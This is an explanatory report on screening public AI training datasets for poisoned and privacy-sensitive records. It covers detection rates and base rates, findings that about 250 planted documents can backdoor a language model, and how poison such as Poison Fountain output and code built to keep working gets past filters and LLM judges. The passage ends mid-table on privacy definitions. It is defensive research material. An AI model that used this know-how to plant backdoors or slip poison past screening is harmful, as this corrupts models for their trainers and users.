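# Detecting Poisoned and Privacy-Sensitive Records in Public Training Datasets Before Training

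## What is screened before release and how screening is scored

Developers train AI models on very large collections of text, images and other material, many of which are public. Most of the contents come from the open web, so almost anyone can get something into them. A record is one unit of such a dataset, such as a document, an image with its caption, or a prompt with its answer. A small number of records can do disproportionate harm. Some are poisoned, meaning that somebody added or altered them to make a model trained on them behave in a way its trainer did not intend. Others expose private information about a real person, such as a home address or medical history, or reveal a credential (a password, API key or other secret that gives access to a system). Screening is the search for both kinds of record before anyone trains a model for use on the data. This work falls mainly to the dataset's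 maintainer, the person or group that assembles, releases and updates it, because removing a record at the source saves every later user from having to find it.

### Where the records come from

Most large text datasets begin with a web crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves each one. The best-known public crawls come from the nonprofit Common Crawl, which releases a new archive about once a month. The October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. Screening one month's archive covers only part of the next month's, because many of the pages are new. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), about a third of that month's pages, 0.7 billion, had addresses that no earlier crawl had visited.

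Image datasets are often distributed as lists of links. LAION-2B and COYO-700M consist of web addresses with captions, and the pictures stay on other people's websites until a user downloads them. Whoever controls a site on the day of the download can change what the user receives. In guidance written with the US National Security Agency and other agencies, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) treats these lists, web crawls, and snapshots of volunteer-written sites as separate categories. Wikipedia, the main example of a volunteer-written site, publishes a snapshot twice a month that includes whatever edits are live at that moment.

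Companies such as Appen pay many workers to collect and label data, then sell the result to developers. Any of those workers could be malicious, as Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*. Models also write some of the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents all the data behind a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The second stage of training used 100 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and more than half came from sources labeled synthetic, including question-and-answer sets built from Reddit and Wikipedia. A name or a planted phrase in the source text may well survive when a model rewrites it, but the rewritten record no longer matches any page on the web.

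Datasets are also built from other datasets, so a bad record missed in one can be copied into the next. The mathematics papers in the Olmo 3 pool, for example, come from Proof-Pile-2, which took them from an earlier collection, RedPajama. Tracing where a bad record ended up is hard, even now that the European Union requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) had located 80 of these summaries, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that most providers name familiar datasets such as Common Crawl but not the version they used. If a maintainer finds poisoned records in one month's archive, outsiders therefore usually cannot tell which models were trained on it.

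### Where a maintainer can step in

A crawl goes through several rounds of reduction before it becomes a training set. Ettinger and colleagues give the count after each one for the web pages in Olmo 3:

| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extracted from 104 Common Crawl archives | 252.6 billion |
| Rules remove spam, adult sites, non-English text and pages of odd length or make-up | 38.8 billion |
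| Exact copies removed | 12.8 billion |
| Near-copies removed | 9.8 billion |
| Long repeated passages cut | 9.7 billion |

The team then sorted the remaining pages by topic and quality, chose how much of each group to use, and released both the full pool and the final mix.

Most detectors use compute on every record, so it matters whether screening comes before or after deduplication. Screening after deduplication leaves 26 times fewer documents to examine than screening the raw crawl. But deduplication discards the number of copies, which may itself be evidence, so a maintainer who wants that number has to save it first. Waiting until the final mix is worse. The Olmo team repeated the highest-quality pages up to seven times in that mix, so a poisoned page that scored well for quality could reach the model seven times.

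Olmo 3 also includes a screening step in the narrow sense. The team gathered 238 million PDF files, which text extraction and deduplication cut to 156 million. The team then filtered these for personal information, meaning information that identifies a living person or can be linked to one. The filter removed 4.9% of the files and left 148 million.

Maintainers can also act before the screening stage, when they collect the data, by refusing a source or recording its content at the time. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also want checks when users download the data, and want maintainers of link lists to refetch the linked material periodically to see whether it has changed. They ask maintainers to certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contained nothing malicious when it was published, though the reliability of such a certificate depends on the error rates of the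 screening behind it. Their guidance calls filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and does not prescribe methods.

### Four counts and the rates they give

A detector typically gives each record a score and flags every record above a chosen cut-off, the threshold. Comparing the flags with the truth yields four counts. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records, 100 of which contain personal information, and a detector produces this (invented) result:

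| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains personal information (target) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all records that are targets, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The detection rate, which many papers call recall or the true positive rate, is the share of targets that the detector flags, here 90 in 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless records that the detector flags, here 198 in 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged records that are targets, here 90 in 288, or about 31%.

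People often confuse the last two rates. In this table, 69% of the flags are wrong even though the false positive rate is only 2%. The 2% is a share of the harmless records, which outnumber the targets 99 to one, while the 69% is a share of the flags.

Plain accuracy, the share of records the detector classifies correctly, hides this problem. The detector above classifies 9,792 records correctly, or 97.9%, while a program that flags nothing classifies 9,900 correctly, or 99%. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, make the same point about predicting cardiac arrests in hospital, where a model can reach 99% accuracy without predicting a single one.

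Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the maintainer raised it until the detector caught only 70 of the 100 targets but flagged just 20 harmless records, precision would rise from 31% to 78%, but 20 more people would be exposed. No threshold is correct in itself, so Bulgakov and Turchin try a range and keep the one with the highest accuracy or the lowest total cost. Total cost is the better guide when targets are rare, because a detector that flags nothing can still have high accuracy.

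### Why rare targets drown in false alarms

Precision depends on how common the targets are, and a short derivation shows how. Take a dataset of N records and write p for the prevalence, D for the detection rate and F for the false positive rate. The dataset then holds p × N targets, of which the detector flags D × p × N. It also holds (1 − p) × N harmless records, of which the detector flags F × (1 − p) × N. Precision is the first group of flags divided by both groups together. N appears in every term and cancels:

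precision = (prevalence × detection rate) / (prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

With the numbers from the table, this gives 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0198), the same 31%. D and F are properties of the detector, at least while the kind of data stays the same, but prevalence depends on the dataset. As prevalence falls, the true-positive term shrinks while the false-positive term barely changes, so precision falls towards zero.

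Poisoned documents can be very rare. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, used 250 poisoned documents to plant a hidden behaviour in a model trained on 260 billion tokens. Documents in the Olmo 3 pool average 934 tokens. At that length, 260 billion tokens is very roughly 260 million documents, so about one document in a million was poisoned.

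For the detector, take one of the better published results. Gao and colleagues report that their method, Telltale, found at least 95.52% of poisoned records in every test and flagged at most 0.61% of harmless ones. (They call the first figure "detection accuracy", but they define it as the detection rate.) Most of those tests used images, with far more poison in the mix, and nobody has shown that the rates carry over to hundreds of millions of web documents. They serve here only as an illustration of what good-looking rates turn into at this scale:

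| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | about 239 | about 11 | 250 |
| Harmless | about 1,586,000 | about 258,414,000 | 259,999,750 |

Of the roughly 1,586,000 flagged documents, 239 are poisoned, which is a precision of 0.015%, or about 6,600 harmless documents for each poisoned one. A person reading one document a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 13 years to read them all. Spot checks would also mislead, because a random sample of 300 flagged documents would contain no poison about 96% of the time, and the maintainer might reasonably decide that the detector was broken.

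A higher detection rate would hardly help. Even at 100%, precision would only rise from 0.0151% to 0.0158%. The false positive rate is what has to fall, and the formula gives the amount. At 50% precision the two groups of flags are equal, so

false positive rate = (prevalence × detection rate) / (1 − prevalence) = 239 / 259,999,750

which is about 0.0000009, or roughly one harmless document in a million. Telltale's 0.61% is more than 6,000 times too high. A maintainer willing to accept one true target in every ten flags could live with about eight in a million, still far below anything in those tests.

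Computer security has faced the same problem. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson argued that a network intrusion detector needs a very low false alarm rate because nearly all traffic is harmless. Overlooking this is called the *base-rate fallacy*. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still raised about one false alarm per hundred harmless events, with a rare exception reaching one per thousand. Telltale's false alarm rate falls between these two rates.

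Base rates are easy to neglect. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) discusses a classic example. If one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people, someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of being ill. This is because about 50 healthy people test positive for every sick person who does. Using counts of people instead of percentages is a known remedy, and a table of counts does the same for a dataset.

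Published evaluations can hide the effect without anyone intending it. Researchers need enough poisoned records to measure anything, so they plant plenty. Here are the same two rates at different prevalences:

| Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|
| 5% | 89% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% |
| 250 in 260 million | 0.015% |

A paper could accurately report 89% precision for a detector tested on data with 5% poison, but a maintainer who expected the same precision on a web crawl would overestimate it by a factor of nearly 6,000. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns about this kind of inflated prevalence. It recommends comparing detectors only at false positive rates low enough to be workable, and reporting false positives against the number of harmless items so that readers can see the workload. A maintainer can instead take the detection rate and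 false positive rate from a paper and recompute precision for their own dataset.

### When low precision is tolerable

At a precision of 0.015%, reading every flagged record is impractical, but deleting them all is still an option. The flagged records in the example make up 0.61% of the dataset. For comparison, the Olmo team removed 4.9% of its PDFs with the personal-information filter and nearly 85% of its raw web pages with simple rules.

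Bulgakov and Turchin have a formula that makes the trade explicit. Write k for the cost of acting on one flag divided by the cost of the harm it might prevent, and e for the chance that acting works. The share of the total harm saved, after paying for the action, is

saving = detection rate × (e − k / precision)

If deletion always works, e is 1, and the saving is positive only while precision is higher than k. At 0.015% precision, the harm from one poisoned document would have to exceed about 6,600 times the cost of handling one flag. If a person reads every flag, the harm may not reach that threshold. Automatically deleting a web page costs almost nothing, so the saving can easily be positive. But the formula adds up harm record by record, which suits leaked phone numbers much better than poison, where many records combine to teach a model one behaviour.

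According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Data Poisoning Detection*, detectors tend to remove legitimate but unusual records, which makes the dataset less diverse. That loss may be slight in a crawl of billions of English pages but serious in a small medical dataset or a collection of text in a rarely written language, which may have been built for its unusual records.

### Bounding what the detector missed

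All of this assumes that the detection rate is known. Researchers can measure it in an experiment because they planted the targets. A maintainer screening a real dataset sees only which records were flagged and doesn't know how many targets were missed.

The usual remedy is to draw a random sample of unflagged records and have people read them. Lawyers who search large document collections for evidence have long done this to estimate *elusion*, which *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant. The field became fixated on a sample size of 2,399, which gives an estimate within two percentage points at 95% confidence, but that margin is wide when the true figure may be a small fraction of one percent.

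When the readers find nothing, a sharper statement is available. Suppose a share p of the unflagged records are targets. The chance that one random record is harmless is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them all are is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a completely clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, illustrates this with a proofreader who finds no typos. The upper bound on the share of pages with typos is 15% after 20 clean pages and 1.5% after 200. Surgeons use the same rule for complications they have not yet seen, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events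 that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for samples above 30. If the sample contains one target, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and if it contains two, to about 6.3/n.

Checking a random sample of the files a filter keeps works well for common personal information. For example, 148 million PDFs survived the Olmo filter. If a maintainer read a random 3,000 of them, about 50 hours of work at a minute each, and found no personal information of the kind the filter targets, we could say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the remaining files contain any. That is still up to 148,000 files. The filter removed about 7.6 million files, so its detection rate would be at least 98% if all of those were true targets, and at least 96% if only half were.

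The sample must be drawn at random from the whole unflagged set, record by record rather than as a few whole files or websites, because records from one place tend to resemble each other. The readers should not know what the detector decided. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of how vendors of legal search tools use statistics, observes that once readers know or can guess how a document was coded before, nothing limits the error in the estimate. Mixing flagged and unflagged records and hiding the flags prevents this problem, and the same reading then also yields an estimate of precision.

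The method fails for poison, which can be too rare for a random sample to catch. If no detector had run on the 260 million documents, 250 of which are poisoned, a random sample of 3,000 would include a poisoned document about once in 350 tries. The maintainer should therefore expect a clean sample whether or not the dataset is poisoned, and that sample would only show that at most 0.1% of the documents, or 260,000, are likely to be poisoned. Lowering that bound to 250 would take a clean sample of about 3.1 million documents, which the same reader, at one document a minute, would need 26 years to read.

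The 3/n bound assumes that readers recognise every target they see. Phone numbers are easy to recognise, but if readers notice only a fraction r of the targets in their sample, the bound becomes 3/(r × n), so missing half of them doubles the bound. For clean-label poison, whose label or answer looks correct to a human reader, r may be close to zero, in which case no practical sample size gives a useful bound.

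## What counts as a poisoned record

So far, this report has counted a record as poisoned if somebody added or altered it to steer a model against its trainer's wishes. This excludes label errors, such as an annotator mistaking a wolf for a husky, and spam, which is written to sell things to people, not to influence a model. It also excludes low-quality text, such as a garbled translation, and ordinary bias, such as when nearly all the nurses in a crawl are women because of how people wrote the pages. All of these can damage a model, sometimes more than poison does.

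The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes much the same distinction. Its reference work on attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), leaves out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. The distinction matters for detection because label errors are mostly scattered and nobody adjusts them to get past a filter, while poisoned records share a purpose and the person who made them may know how the filter works.

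### Intent, content and effect

Defining poison by intent is hard to apply because a maintainer cannot see intent in a file. A maintainer could instead judge a record by whether its content is false or broken, or by its effect on a model, but both tests give odd results in practice.

Suppose a company's rival posts a true story about a product recall under thousands of articles, rewording it each time. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) shows that such comments can reach training data. Every comment would pass a fact check, but a model trained on them might learn to associate the brand with danger. A worried customer could have written any one of them in good faith. Only the intent differs, and the dataset's maintainer sees at most indirect signs of it, such as a suspicious number of similar posts.

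Artists can use a tool called Nightshade to alter their pictures slightly before putting them online. Each picture looks the same to a person and its caption is still correct, but a model trained on it learns the wrong association. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that fewer than 100 such images can corrupt what the image generator Stable Diffusion XL produces for a given prompt. Artists do this to protect their work from unlicensed training, an aim many people would consider fair. The images still count as poisoned under the definition, because the artist wants the model to fail and the trainer does not, but the term doesn't imply that the artist did anything wrong. A maintainer may not need to find these images to reduce their effect, since simple processing such as upscaling weakens protections of this kind.

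Poison Fountain, a service that launched in January 2026, generates faulty code and text for website owners to pass to AI crawlers. The intent is stated on the project's website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026. Three of them checked 322 of the responses for false facts, broken logic, and misused or nonexistent programming functions, and found a defect in 68%. A content test would therefore clear almost a third of the output of a service built for poisoning. The researchers did not train a model on the output, so their study does not show how much harm it does.

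Their results on filtering are discouraging. They ran the code through the cleaning steps behind StarCoder2, a family of open models for programming, and 93.6% of it survived, compared with 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub. As a detector, this pipeline would have a detection rate of 6.4% and a false positive rate of 5%, hardly better than deleting files at random. Three pipelines for web text kept between 0.1% and 50.8% of the service's prose. A rule requiring most words to contain a letter caused most of the removals, and it removed genuine technical documentation even more often.

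Zhang and colleagues also tried six LLM judges (language models prompted to flag suspicious records), giving them the same criteria as the human checkers. The judges' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, while the humans agreed with each other at 0.92. Checking that imported libraries exist would not help much either. Only 3% of the Poison Fountain files had an import that did not resolve, compared with 10% in The Stack, a widely used collection of real code. The usual fault was a real function used wrongly, which a maintainer would notice only by running or understanding the code. A list of known bad files would never match, because Poison Fountain generates new output for each request. The amounts are small so far. Common Crawl stored 14 documents from the service's own feed in the first half of 2026.

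Some poisoned code has no defects. *Train in Vain* (2026) describes how owners of code datasets can deter unauthorised training by poisoning the code in a way that keeps every program working. A standard code analyser with 33 rules raised identical alerts on the clean and poisoned versions of 984 programs. A classifier trained on examples of both did no better, because any threshold that caught more poison also flagged clean code, with false positive rates reaching 100%.

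Judging by effect has a different weakness. Effect is a property of a set of records, and a single record may have none, so effect cannot settle whether one record is poisoned. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents planted a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present), but 100 did not. A maintainer who tested those documents one at a time would pass every one. The same goes for harmless-looking text that transmits a hidden trait in bulk.

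A poisoned record is therefore best defined by the intent behind it, with its content and effect as evidence of that intent. In practice, a maintainer can remove a record based on this evidence without determining the motive.

### Kinds of poison

Wrong-label poison pairs a record with a false label or answer, such as a picture of a stop sign labeled as a speed limit. Clean-label poison, such as a Nightshade image with an accurate caption, looks correct to a person. Both terms describe the record, whereas NIST groups attacks by what the attacker wants from the model. An availability violation makes a system less usable, and an integrity violation makes it produce wrong output that the attacker chose.

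| Kind | What the trained model does | Place in NIST's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Quality-degrading | Performs worse in general | Availability violation |
| Targeted | Fails on particular inputs chosen in advance | Integrity violation |
| Backdoor | Behaves normally until the trigger appears | Integrity violation, and for generative models also a privacy compromise |
| Opinion-steering | Favours or disparages a person, product or view | No entry of its own, but closest to integrity |

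Vassilev and colleagues list clean-label poisoning under both availability and integrity because an attacker can use it for either. The other kinds also overlap. For example, *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) studies backdoors that slant a model's opinions. Backdoors are the hardest kind for a maintainer to notice after training because the finished model passes ordinary tests, whereas poison that degrades quality makes the model noticeably worse.

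### How many records an attacker needs

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* notes that most research on backdoors has measured poison as a share of the data, often up to 5%. In a web crawl of 260 million documents, 5% is 13 million, far more than an attacker could realistically plant. Experiments that Souly and colleagues published in October 2025 suggest that the share is the wrong measure.

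The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and they trained three models for each combination, 72 in all. The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This behaviour is harmless, and it is easy to measure because gibberish has high *perplexity* (each next word is hard to predict).

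The team compared what each model wrote with and without the trigger on 300 prompts, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while the models still wrote coherent text without the trigger. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's, so the poisoned share fell about 22-fold with little change in the result.

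Two further experiments also suggested that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned records rather than their share of the data. In the first, the team resumed training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still tracked the number of poisoned records the model had seen. The second experiment tested *fine-tuning*, the shorter training that makes a model into an assistant. Raising the number of clean records from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

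The figure of 250 may not hold in general, because the behaviours tested were simple, the largest model was small by current standards, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The team also did not test whether a backdoor survives the full process that turns a raw model into a product.

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) planted harmless language-switching triggers in models of up to 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The triggers worked between 89.6% and 99.3% of the time, most reliably in the largest model. But the team used 25,600 poisoned records per trigger, about a hundred times as many as Souly and colleagues did, so the result shows that backdoors work at that scale but not how few records they need.

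In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives later training. They poisoned the raw training data of a 4-billion-parameter model, then trained it on clean data to carry out tasks on a computer. When 0.1% of the raw data was poisoned, roughly 500,000 documents, the finished model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts containing a common trigger. A rarer trigger worked on 10.5%. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts, though that figure comes from a single training run. The gibberish experiments produced a much stronger backdoor with a tenth as many poisoned documents. More complicated behaviours probably need more records, at least if they have to survive later training.

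Because a backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, a maintainer can stop it without finding all of them. If 250 documents plant the gibberish backdoor and 100 do not, a detector that finds 60% of the 250 is enough. An attacker can respond by planting more, but at Telltale's detection rate of 95.52%, they would have to plant more than 2,200 for over 100 to get through. Screening can therefore greatly increase the number of documents an attacker needs, provided that the detection rate holds for this kind of poison and the maintainer can tolerate the false positives.

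### When counts matter and when proportions do

Common sense suggests that clean data should dilute poison. A theory published in September 2026 gives conditions under which it does. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, study quality-degrading poison and measure damage as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. In their training runs, damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share:

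damage ≈ C × share^a

Surprisingly, the exponent a was not a whole number. If training responded smoothly to poison, a small share of poisoned data would shift the model's parameters by a proportional amount. Loss is flat at its lowest point, so the damage would then grow with the square of that share, giving a = 2. Some part of the process must therefore respond less smoothly.

Their explanation is that much of the useful information sits in rare, extreme records. They analyse a simplified learner with a limit, τ, on how much any one record can influence it. Raising τ lets the learner use more of the rare information but also gives a poisoned record more influence. The best τ balances these two effects and depends on how much clean data the learner has for each feature it must learn.

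Where clean data are scarce, a poisoned record that lands on a feature has little to outweigh it. It causes an error of about τ, or τ² once squared, and the fraction of features hit is proportional to the share. Writing q for how quickly extreme records thin out, and K and C for constants,

damage = K / τ^q + C × share × τ²

Choosing τ to minimise this gives damage proportional to share^(q/(q+2)). Where clean data are ample, every feature gets both clean and poisoned records, and the poison's pull is averaged down to share × τ before squaring:

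damage = (A / τ^(q−1) + B × share × τ)²

The minimum is now proportional to share^(2−2/q). With q = 2, the exponent is 1 where clean data are ample and 0.5 where they are scarce, so removing 99% of the poison would cut the damage by a factor of 100 in the first case but only 10 in the second.

The scarce case also suggests why the number of poisoned records can matter. The fraction of features hit is roughly the number of poisoned records divided by the number of features, and clean records about other features do not change it. A trigger is the extreme example, because almost no clean record contains it. This is an extrapolation, though, because Halder and colleagues model a general loss of quality and do not calculate how many records a backdoor needs.

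In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) use a very small classifier to calculate how strong a backdoor trigger must be as the poisoned share of the training data falls. Strength here means how far the trigger moves a record from its normal appearance. The required strength grows as the square root of 1/share if the classifier can only weigh fixed features, but only as the fourth root if it can learn new ones, as modern networks do. For the 22-fold fall in share in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the trigger would have to be about 2.2 times as strong with learned features, compared with 4.7 times with fixed ones. The smaller increase is consistent with an attack needing a nearly constant number of poisoned records, but does not fully explain it, because those experiments used the same kind of trigger throughout. The theory also predicts that the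 backdoor hardly changes accuracy on clean data, so a maintainer cannot expect a drop in quality to reveal it.

The proportion of poisoned examples still affects whether a backdoor stays hidden. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, with between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the model learned the backdoor, but the backdoor stayed inactive on ordinary prompts mainly when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. Under that condition, 31 of 36 backdoored models showed the backdoor behavior on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger.

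### Why a backdoor can look like an ordinary feature

Even when a dataset contains many poisoned records, something has to distinguish them from the rest of the data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that the data alone cannot do this.

1. A feature is any yes-or-no property of a record, such as whether a picture contains cat ears. Containing the trigger is therefore a feature like any other.
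2. Statistical methods with guarantees against planted data rely on knowing what clean data look like, for instance that values follow something close to a bell curve.
3. Nobody has such a description of natural images.
4. A planted feature can look natural, and a natural feature can work as a trigger.
5. The same dataset could therefore have arisen with or without an attacker. A detector that sees only the dataset has to give the same answer in both cases, so in one of them it is wrong.

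The evidence for step 4 is two demonstrations on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. In one, the team pasted hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels alone. The edited pictures were reasonably plausible, and the resulting model tended to predict "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else. In the other, the team left the dataset unchanged and found that adding a tennis ball to an input photograph was enough to make a model predict "tennis ball", because of how that class looks in ImageNet. By the intent definition, the hats are poison and the tennis balls are not, but both affect a model's predictions in much the same way.

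Step 3 is the most open to criticism. We may lack a formula for natural images or web text, but we know some things about them, and a rough assumption can be good enough to catch real attacks. Khaddaj and colleagues would agree, since they build a detector themselves. They conclude only that every detector depends on some assumption, and that an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

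### What each family of detectors assumes

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what each one assumes, then add their own assumption, shown in the last row of this table.

| Approach | Assumption | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Look for outliers in a model's internal representations | Poisoned and clean records form separate groups there | Poison designed to blend in |
| Look for a trigger of a certain form | The trigger is, for example, small or faint | A large natural object, such as a hat |
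| Look for records that do not help with clean data | Poison never improves accuracy on clean records | Clean-label poison that also teaches something true |
| Train so that a few records cannot change the result | Useful features appear in more records than the attacker controls | Rare features that the model needs |
| Look for the strongest feature | The trigger affects the model more than any natural feature does | A natural feature that is stronger |

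To measure strength, they write g(k) for a model's average output on records with a feature when its training set holds k other records with that feature. The strength at k is g(k+1) − g(k), the difference that one more record makes. One more photograph of a rare dog breed teaches a model a lot, while one more patch of sky teaches it almost nothing. They illustrated this by putting a small red square on 1% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and training 100,000 models on random halves of the data. (Their actual detector uses a cheaper approximation.)

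One argument for assuming that a backdoor trigger is stronger than any natural feature is that a stronger natural feature would itself make a better backdoor, so a defender would have no reason to prefer removing the weaker trigger. This is persuasive for a maintainer who cares only about effect, but less so for one who wants to stop a particular attacker, because the attacker needs only a backdoor that works and could let the detector flag stronger natural features instead.

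Detectors that examine a record's text rely on the assumption that poison leaves a recognisable mark, but the working code in *Train in Vain* is a clear counterexample. Checks on where a record came from and whether it has changed since don't need this assumption, because they use information from outside the record. They can distinguish a planted hat from a natural one even when nothing in the picture shows the difference, but only if somebody kept track of the picture's origin.

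## What counts as a privacy-sensitive record

A record is privacy-sensitive if its presence in a public dataset could harm a real person or the owner of an account. Unlike poisoned records, most privacy-sensitive records were not created to change a model. A crawler might copy a spreadsheet that a clinic left on an open server, a CV that a jobseeker posted, or code that a programmer published with a password still in it. Lawyers, philosophers, maintainers and the people who label test data for detectors differ on which records count as sensitive.

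### Identifiers, sensitive attributes and credentials

| Kind | Examples | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct identifier | Full name, email address, passport number, recognisable face | Points to one person, more or less by itself |
| Indirect identifier | Date of birth, sex, postcode, employer | Narrows the field, and several together may leave one person |
| Sensitive attribute | Health, religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation | Makes identification more harmful |
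| Credential | Password, API key | Gives access to whoever finds it |

Direct identifiers are often less exact than they look. Thousands of people share the name Maria Garcia, and a passport number, though unique to one person, means little to anyone who cannot look it up.

A sensitive attribute does not identify anyone by itself. An anonymous post about living with HIV becomes dangerous when another detail in it, such as a username the writer uses elsewhere, connects it to a person. EU law gives extra protection to a fixed list of sensitive attributes, including health, religion and political opinions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, warns in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* that some information outside the list, such as financial and location data, can also have serious consequences.

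A credential can be privacy-sensitive even if it contains no personal information. For example, the key to a company's cloud storage could give access to the files of thousands of customers. The owner can cancel a leaked key, unlike a leaked diagnosis, so a maintainer who finds one has good reason to warn the owner as well as delete it from the dataset.

### How date of birth, sex and postcode identify someone

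Imagine a country of 300 million people with 30,000 postcodes, each home to 10,000 residents. Half the residents are female, and their dates of birth are spread evenly over 80 years, which gives 29,200 possible dates. This is how many people match a given resident's details on average, counting the resident:

| Known details | People who match |
|---|---|
| Sex | 150 million |
| Date of birth | about 10,300 |
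| Postcode | 10,000 |
| Date of birth and sex | about 5,100 |
| Postcode and sex | 5,000 |
| Postcode and date of birth | about 1.3 |
| All three | about 1.2 |

Date of birth and sex together have 58,400 possible combinations, far more than the 10,000 people in a postcode. Each of the other 9,999 residents has a 1 in 58,400 chance of sharing both, so the chance that none of them does is

(1 − 1/58,400)^9,999 ≈ 0.84

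The three details therefore single out about 84% of residents. Real postcodes vary in size, and real ages are less evenly distributed. In 2000, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated the figure for the United States at 87%, and in 2006 Philippe Golle recalculated it as 63%.

Naming the person a record singles out takes a second source. In the 1990s, Sweeney compared the voter roll of Cambridge, Massachusetts, with hospital data that a state agency had released without names. Six voters had the same birth date as the governor, William Weld. Three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his postcode, so Sweeney could pick out his medical records. Voter rolls omit residents who have not registered, so a single match is strong evidence of identity but not proof.

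A detector that looks only for names and passport numbers would not flag the hospital data. It would also miss a forum post by "the only midwife on the island", or two posts under one username where the first mentions a birthday and the second a town. Less precise details make people much harder to identify. If each record gave the year of birth instead of the full date, it would match about 62 residents of its imaginary postcode instead of one.

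### Three definitions

The United States has no single legal definition of *personally identifiable information*, or PII. Federal agencies use a definition that covers any information that can distinguish or trace a person's identity, alone or combined with other information linked or linkable to that person. State data breach laws are often much narrower and typically require a name together with an item from a list, such as a Social Security number. California's general privacy law covers any information that someone could reasonably link to a person or household, but it exempts information that is lawfully public.

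Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *personal data* means "any information" about an identified or identifiable person. A person is identifiable if the holder of the data or anyone else could identify them by "means reasonably likely to be used". Indirect identifiers clearly count, and a harmless remark about someone's taste in music may count too. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) notes that the phrase "any information" is meant to make the definition broad.

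The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum instead defines privacy as *contextual integrity*, which means that information flows in the way its setting leads people to expect, whether or not it is secret. A flow has five parts: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. If a patient tells a doctor about a pregnancy in confidence, the doctor can tell a colleague who is treating the patient without violating the patient's privacy. Telling the patient's employer would violate it, even though only the recipient has changed. Nissenbaum would ask whether a new kind of flow serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did, rather than treat it as automatically wrong.

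These definitions come apart on ordinary examples:

| Record | Federal PII | GDPR personal data | Contextual integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
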